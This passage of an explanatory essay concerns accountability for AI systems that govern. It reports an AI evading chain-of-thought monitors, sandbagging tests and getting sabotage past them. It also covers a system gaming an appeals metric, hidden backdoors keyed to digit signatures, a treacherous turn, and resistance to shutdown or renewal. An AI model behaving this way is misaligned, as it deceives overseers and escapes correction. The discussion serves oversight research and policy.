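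The proof also doesn't show that the input data is correct. If a clerk types the wrong date of birth and the office refuses the claim because of it, the office can still prove that it applied its rules correctly to that date. A commitment stops anyone from changing the date later without leaving a trace, but only the claimant or a record from elsewhere can show that the original date was wrong.

Somebody also has to choose the question. Debates over whether a payment followed the formula could reach the right answer every time even if the formula ignored the cost of childcare. If the agency sets the questions, it can avoid the ones that would embarrass it. A parliament or an ombudsman could set them instead, but "Is this formula fair?" has no single step that Bob can point to and a judge can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a related doubt about the theory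 itself, arguing that research on overseeing stronger systems should centre on learning. An AI model learns from examples, often for tasks nobody has defined exactly, so the debaters may have no agreed calculation to trace.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

There are also faults that no amount of testing can reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a model's trainer can hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to make it give whatever answer the trainer wants.

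The method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a lender buys a program that approves or refuses loans, and the company that built it has added a backdoor. The程序 approves any application whose least important digits, such as the pennies in the applicant's income and rent, form a valid signature. The company can then sell approvals by telling applicants how to adjust their pennies. An auditor who tested the program with a billion ordinary applications would almost certainly see nothing wrong, because finding one that triggered the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature.

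An auditor who could open the program might notice the extra rule. But for certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some mathematical problems are too hard to solve. It shows that a clean audit cannot always rule out a backdoor, though not that every model has one or that careless criminals leave no traces. A zero-knowledge proof that the lender applies the same program to everyone would not help either, because the backdoor is part of that program.

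Removing a backdoor may be easier than finding one. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues published methods for cleaning a model without knowing whether it contained a backdoor, though these work only under assumptions about the task the model has learned. Another defence is to supervise the training. In the harder version of the attack, the trainer can follow the prescribed method, use the prescribed data, and control only the random numbers. A regulator could require the company to use numbers drawn in public, as in the visa lottery, and to prove that it had used them.

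That would block this attack, but proofs about training are still at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 16 to 131 seconds to prove a challenge of 512 tokens, depending on model size, while large models are trained on trillions of tokens. The regulator would also have to be involved from the start of training, because a company that has finished training has already chosen its random numbers.

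## What if no overseer can follow the system's reasons?

A regulator could supervise an AI system's training from the first day and still not understand its decisions. Until now, someone with access to the documents has usually been able to follow a ruler's reasons. If a controlling system reasoned in ways that no human could follow, a court might not understand a decision even after receiving a full and honest explanation. Rost argues that the usual checks would then fail together. His paper is a preprint, and he has some interest in the problem being serious because he runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI.

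### How the checks fail together

Rost begins with an assumption he finds in several theories of legitimate government, that there is a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He calls this "cognitive comparability". The American philosopher John Rawls held that officials must justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so citizens must be able to assess those reasons. Pettit wants people to contest arbitrary interference, so they must be able to recognise it. Raz allows people to obey an authority whose reasoning they cannot follow, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost thinks the assumption has gone unexamined because it has always held.

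His next premise is that information, debate and sanction normally work as separate checks. Legislatures make central banks independent because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. In return, the bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders testify to the legislature, and politicians choose their successors. Legislators can still ask questions if the minutes are uninformative, and politicians can still look for a better successor if the governor evades those questions.

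However, all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge for themselves. Minutes are useful only to people who can interpret them, and politicians cannot sensibly replace a governor without some idea of whether she did badly. Legislators can judge a central bank because the gap in expertise is limited, but they would lose that ability with an AI system far better than people at everything relevant to governing.

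Checks with a shared weakness fail in the same way as auditors who all overlook the same kind of abuse. Rost gives no numbers, but if three checks each miss one abuse in five for unrelated reasons, only 0.8% of abuses (0.2³) get past all three. If the checks miss the same abuses because they all rely on the same experts, 20% get through.

Rost applies this reasoning to a fairly favourable case. He imagines one AI system with a limited job, such as verifying that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep their other powers, can override or dissolve the system, and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the failure does not depend on malice.

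### Is the result built in?

Rost's argument looks circular because he takes his standards from theories that require people to understand and contest power, then applies them to a system he defines as far beyond people. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while sentencing software partly fails the standard for legitimacy.

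That reply is not enough, because a test can distinguish well between ordinary cases and still have only one possible result in an extreme one. In his better reply, he accepts that his standards embody democratic commitments, and asks whether each failure reveals a fault in the proposed government or a limit of the theory. The argument is then about what would happen if the gap became wide enough, not whether it will.

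In his companion paper, Rost looks for early signs of strain in six existing arrangements, ranging from sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments. He rated all six himself, and he admits that he cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker rules, since companies designed their voluntary commitments to be weak. He already rates accountability for the use of COMPAS, the sentencing software, as strained. It predicts reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers, so an agency can evidently escape scrutiny without using a sophisticated system.

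Rost is also less certain about accountability than the preprint's main argument suggests. He classes its failure as one that better technology might repair, but adds that this may understate the problem of the checks failing together. He is more pessimistic about legitimacy and domination, which he thinks need new theory.

### Could citizens ever follow the state?

Most voters cannot explain how interest rates affect prices, and nobody understands everything a modern government does. If accountability required citizens to follow all their rulers' reasons, no large state would ever have been accountable.

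People who can't follow the Bank of England's reasoning can still check its results against its 2% inflation target. Its governor must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from that target. When inflation passed 11% in October 2022, anybody could see that the bank had missed it. It was much harder to tell whether the bank should have raised interest rates sooner or whether energy prices had made the miss unavoidable. Economists outside the bank argued about this in public, using much the same methods as those inside.

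As with strength, citizens do not have to match the controlling system's understanding themselves if independent experts can. Accountability would fail for this reason only if none of those experts, including those with their own AI systems, could follow the system's reasons.

It is also uncertain whether such a system's reasoning would be incomprehensible or merely opaque. Rost says a diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge, because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. He expects a superhuman system's reasoning to be different, since a system that governed better by thinking in ways people cannot would lose its advantage if it had to think as they do. But it might govern better just because it was faster and had read more. Each step of its reasoning could then be ordinary, like the multiplications in a flood forecast. Rost accepts that engineers may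 be able to solve the problem if it is only opacity.

People can learn at least some superhuman reasoning. In 2023 researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, and showed examples to four grandmasters, who became better at finding the program's moves. However, chess is a narrow domain, and grandmasters are unusually capable students. When nobody has explained a system, a court may not know whether an explanation is impossible or just hasn't been found. The court should be slow to accept that a system's reasons are beyond human understanding when the agency making that claim would benefit from not having to explain them.

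### Rule by algorithm

People could lose the ability to understand their government's decisions well before a superhuman AI exists. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He distinguishes the secret collection of data from opacity, which is reasoning that people cannot access or cannot understand. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces their scope for both.

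Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a computer puts each item wherever there is room, so a book may sit beside a saucepan. Everybody understands that the purpose is to save space, but no worker could find the goods without the computer to plot a route. Danaher thinks citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors a government program uses, and that understanding its purpose in this general way would not be enough.

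The warehouse is a better example of dependence than of incomprehensibility. "Put it where there is room" is a simple rule, and the computer can list every location. The workers have lost the ability to manage without the computer, as a country might after twenty years of automated benefits.

Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, because they can catch tax evaders and may be less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review would keep them legitimate. Reviewers cannot check a program that nobody can interpret, and if only experts can interpret it, everybody else has to defer to them. People already defer to experts, but Danaher considers this a compromise worth escaping if possible, and he thinks data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everybody else. This seems too hard on experts, because deference is much less dangerous when they disagree in public and a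 court can hear from both sides.

He also doubts that giving each citizen an AI assistant would help. Most people could not build their own, so they would depend on whoever built it for them. When he wrote, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but top players could handicap their teams by second-guessing the computer. A citizen might likewise get the best results by doing whatever her assistant advised, without understanding the decision any better.

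Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to them, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Even if algorithms have no such duties, the minister who installed one does, and he fails a claimant if he cannot tell her why she lost her income. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* accepts that algocracy has troubling implications for social justice but holds that governments still seem to have good reasons to use algorithms to support decisions. Those reasons are strongest when an official can disagree with the algorithm and say why.

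### Judging a ruler by its record

Raz's service conception offers the most promising answer, because it lets people judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning. To judge that record, they need some idea of what would have happened without the authority. Rost thinks people can form one for central banks and public health authorities, even though these bodies change the conditions in which they operate. But a far more capable system might change society so much that nobody could work out what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and shape the measures by which people judged it.

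Suppose a benefits office measures a system's errors by counting successful appeals. In the first year the system wrongs 20,000 people and 10% appeal, all successfully, so the office counts 2,000 errors. The next year the system sends more reassuring letters. It wrongs 25,000 people, but only 4% appeal, again all successfully, so the office counts 1,000 errors. The official count has halved while the real number of errors has risen by a quarter. If developers trained the system to reduce successful appeals, it could arrive at such letters by trial and error, without intending to deceive anyone.

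An auditor who checked a random sample of decisions would catch this, because the letters would not affect her count. Rost's deeper worry is that only the system might understand whether a measure captures what people care about. This seems exaggerated for benefits, since people know they want claimants to get the right amount. It is more plausible for keeping the peace between nuclear powers, where nobody may know which signs of danger to count.

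A government could also keep a comparison group by leaving a random tenth of claimants to human officials. If the system wrongs 20,000 people a year and an office run entirely by officials would wrong 60,000, keeping this group would mean wronging about 4,000 more people a year. That would be hard to justify to those people, but the government could tell whether the system was still better and would keep a staff who could assess claims.

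No such comparison is possible for a country's foreign policy or for very rare disasters. Even if the risk of a disaster were the same every year, twenty years without one would be compatible with an annual risk of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A good record is even weaker evidence about a system that might behave differently once nobody could stop it.

### When harm stops counting as evidence

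A defender of the system might respond to any bad result by saying that the system had reasons beyond human understanding. The same defence appears in theology. One argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. According to IEET, one or two cases of truly pointless suffering would make a pretty good case against God. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to conclude that suffering that looks pointless really is.

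In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher finds the same pattern in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on AI. Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a clever enough AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, a possibility he called the "treacherous turn". Here too, people cannot infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher thinks this reasoning may either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people another reason to fear such an AI.

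In his comparison, good behaviour stops counting as evidence that an AI is safe. Similarly, if people excuse a ruler because they cannot understand its reasons, they no longer treat harm as evidence against it. Suppose people are 90% sure that a system governs well, and it closes a hospital that seems to be needed. If they think a good system would do this 1% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, their confidence should fall to about 31%. If they decide that a good system might have hidden reasons and would close the hospital just as often as a bad one, their confidence should stay at 90%, even if the closure harms many patients.

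The excuse also deprives the system's defenders of their best argument. If people cannot recognise bad results, they cannot recognise good ones either, so the defenders can no longer appeal to the system's record, as Raz's theory requires. Sceptical theists are in a better position because the God they defend is perfectly good by definition, whereas whether the machine governs well is still in dispute.

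Some decisions that look harmful are wise, and a forum that punished every painful one would make the system timid. A sensible compromise is to ask the system to predict the harm and the benefit before it acts. If it closes the hospital and predicts that deaths in the region will fall within two years, people can count the deaths without understanding the reasoning behind the prediction.

### An actor that argues better than the forum

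Debate is supposed to help a forum find out whether the actor behaved well, but it may mislead the forum if the actor can win the argument even when it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human.

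The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared. They shifted opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it 4.6 points further than the debaters. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

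The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Making more factual claims was associated with being more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The listeners were also poor judges of honesty, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

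The participants were not a parliamentary committee, and they had no expert to rebut the AI. Still, the experiments suggest two precautions. When the researchers made an AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, so a forum could limit the length of a system's answers and take longer to consider them. It could also wait before deciding, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months later. Neither precaution is certain to work against a more capable system, which might need only fifty words to persuade people.

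### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought. Developers use other programs to search this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This gives overseers a rare view of a system's reasons, but only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring a model's reasoning became harder with GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors. The company's more detailed safety report, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls this "a substantial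 decrease" in monitorability. The year before, a paper co-written by OpenAI researchers had called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of reasoning disguised as innocent text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model can get fewer flags by behaving better or by hiding more. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if the two misbehaved equally often. The drop in flags alone therefore doesn't show that Astra behaves better, just as a fall in appeals doesn't show that a benefits office is making fewer mistakes. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that Astra behaves better, so concealment is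 probably not the whole explanation.

Astra also uses a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work in numbers before it writes any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared the precedent more than the effect on Astra, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

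All of this is evidence that Astra's reasoning is opaque, but it doesn't show that Astra has thoughts no human could follow. Developers can partly choose to limit opacity. A company that trained a model to be as capable as possible, without regard for whether people could read its reasoning, might make that reasoning unreadable long before greater capability required it.

### Which remedies work without understanding?

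Rost suggests confining such a system to work whose outcomes people can judge. Paying benefits qualifies, because an auditor can calculate the right payment by hand. Preventing a war does not, because if no war breaks out, nobody learns whether one was coming. People also need to see the outcome soon enough to act on it. If a pension reform takes forty years to succeed or fail, voters will have very little evidence by the next election.

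The harder part is keeping the system confined. Rost expects legislatures to hand a successful system more work, one sensible decision at a time. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers and get such good results that people forgive it. The limits may also be vague, since decisions about benefits also affect wages and housing.

The European Union's experience suggests that advisory limits are weak. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law concerns something better left to member states, and if enough of them do, the European Commission must reconsider. This procedure was first triggered in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments did not support it, and it could lawfully have gone ahead. A court that could enforce the limits on an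 AI system would be a better safeguard. Its judges could recognise a breach more easily if the law listed permitted tasks rather than broad purposes.

Several systems could also check one another, a possibility that Rost leaves out of his main case but thinks promising. If two systems disagree, a forum knows that at least one is wrong, even if it can follow neither. It doesn't know which, so the law would need a rule for what happens next, perhaps passing the matter to human officials. Debate between AI systems is meant to go further by reducing the disagreement to something a judge can check. Agreement is less informative, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and systems may also cooperate, as hundreds of supposedly isolated agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

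A mandate that expires lets people remove a system without proving it did anything wrong. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and went home. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. Those conditions did not last. Sulla became dictator with no fixed term after winning a civil war, and Caesar later took the office for life.

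Renewal can also become a habit. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed a surveillance power that the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Each expiry date gave Congress a chance to reconsider the power, but it repeatedly extended it and made little use of these chances until Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection to the public in 2013. Congress ended the collection in 2015 and let the power itself lapse in 2020. An AI system's mandate could be renewed with as little scrutiny, especially if the system helped to write the case for its own renewal.

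Shutdown requires even less understanding, because a minister can switch off a machine without following any of its reasoning. The difficulty is making sure it stays off. Rost considers three reasons why a system might not resist shutdown. Its goals might include accepting correction, but giving it such goals is the alignment problem again. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system so capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. He also allows that the system might conclude on its own that it will govern better if people can stop it.

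The third possibility deserves more attention than Rost gives it, because being capable does not by itself give a system power. A legislature can keep the system from controlling its own electricity supply or the bank that makes the payments. It can also require the system to stop unless officials renew its permission every week, so that it cannot keep running merely because nobody has switched it off.

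People must also decide when to use the switch. If they cannot tell good government from bad, the threat of shutdown will give the system no reason to behave well. An expiry date or a routine handover removes the need to detect wrongdoing, but somebody has to do the work while the system is off. Ministers will be very reluctant to switch it off if that would stop every benefit payment in the country. The officials who handle the random tenth of claims could at least keep the most urgent payments going and train others to handle the rest.
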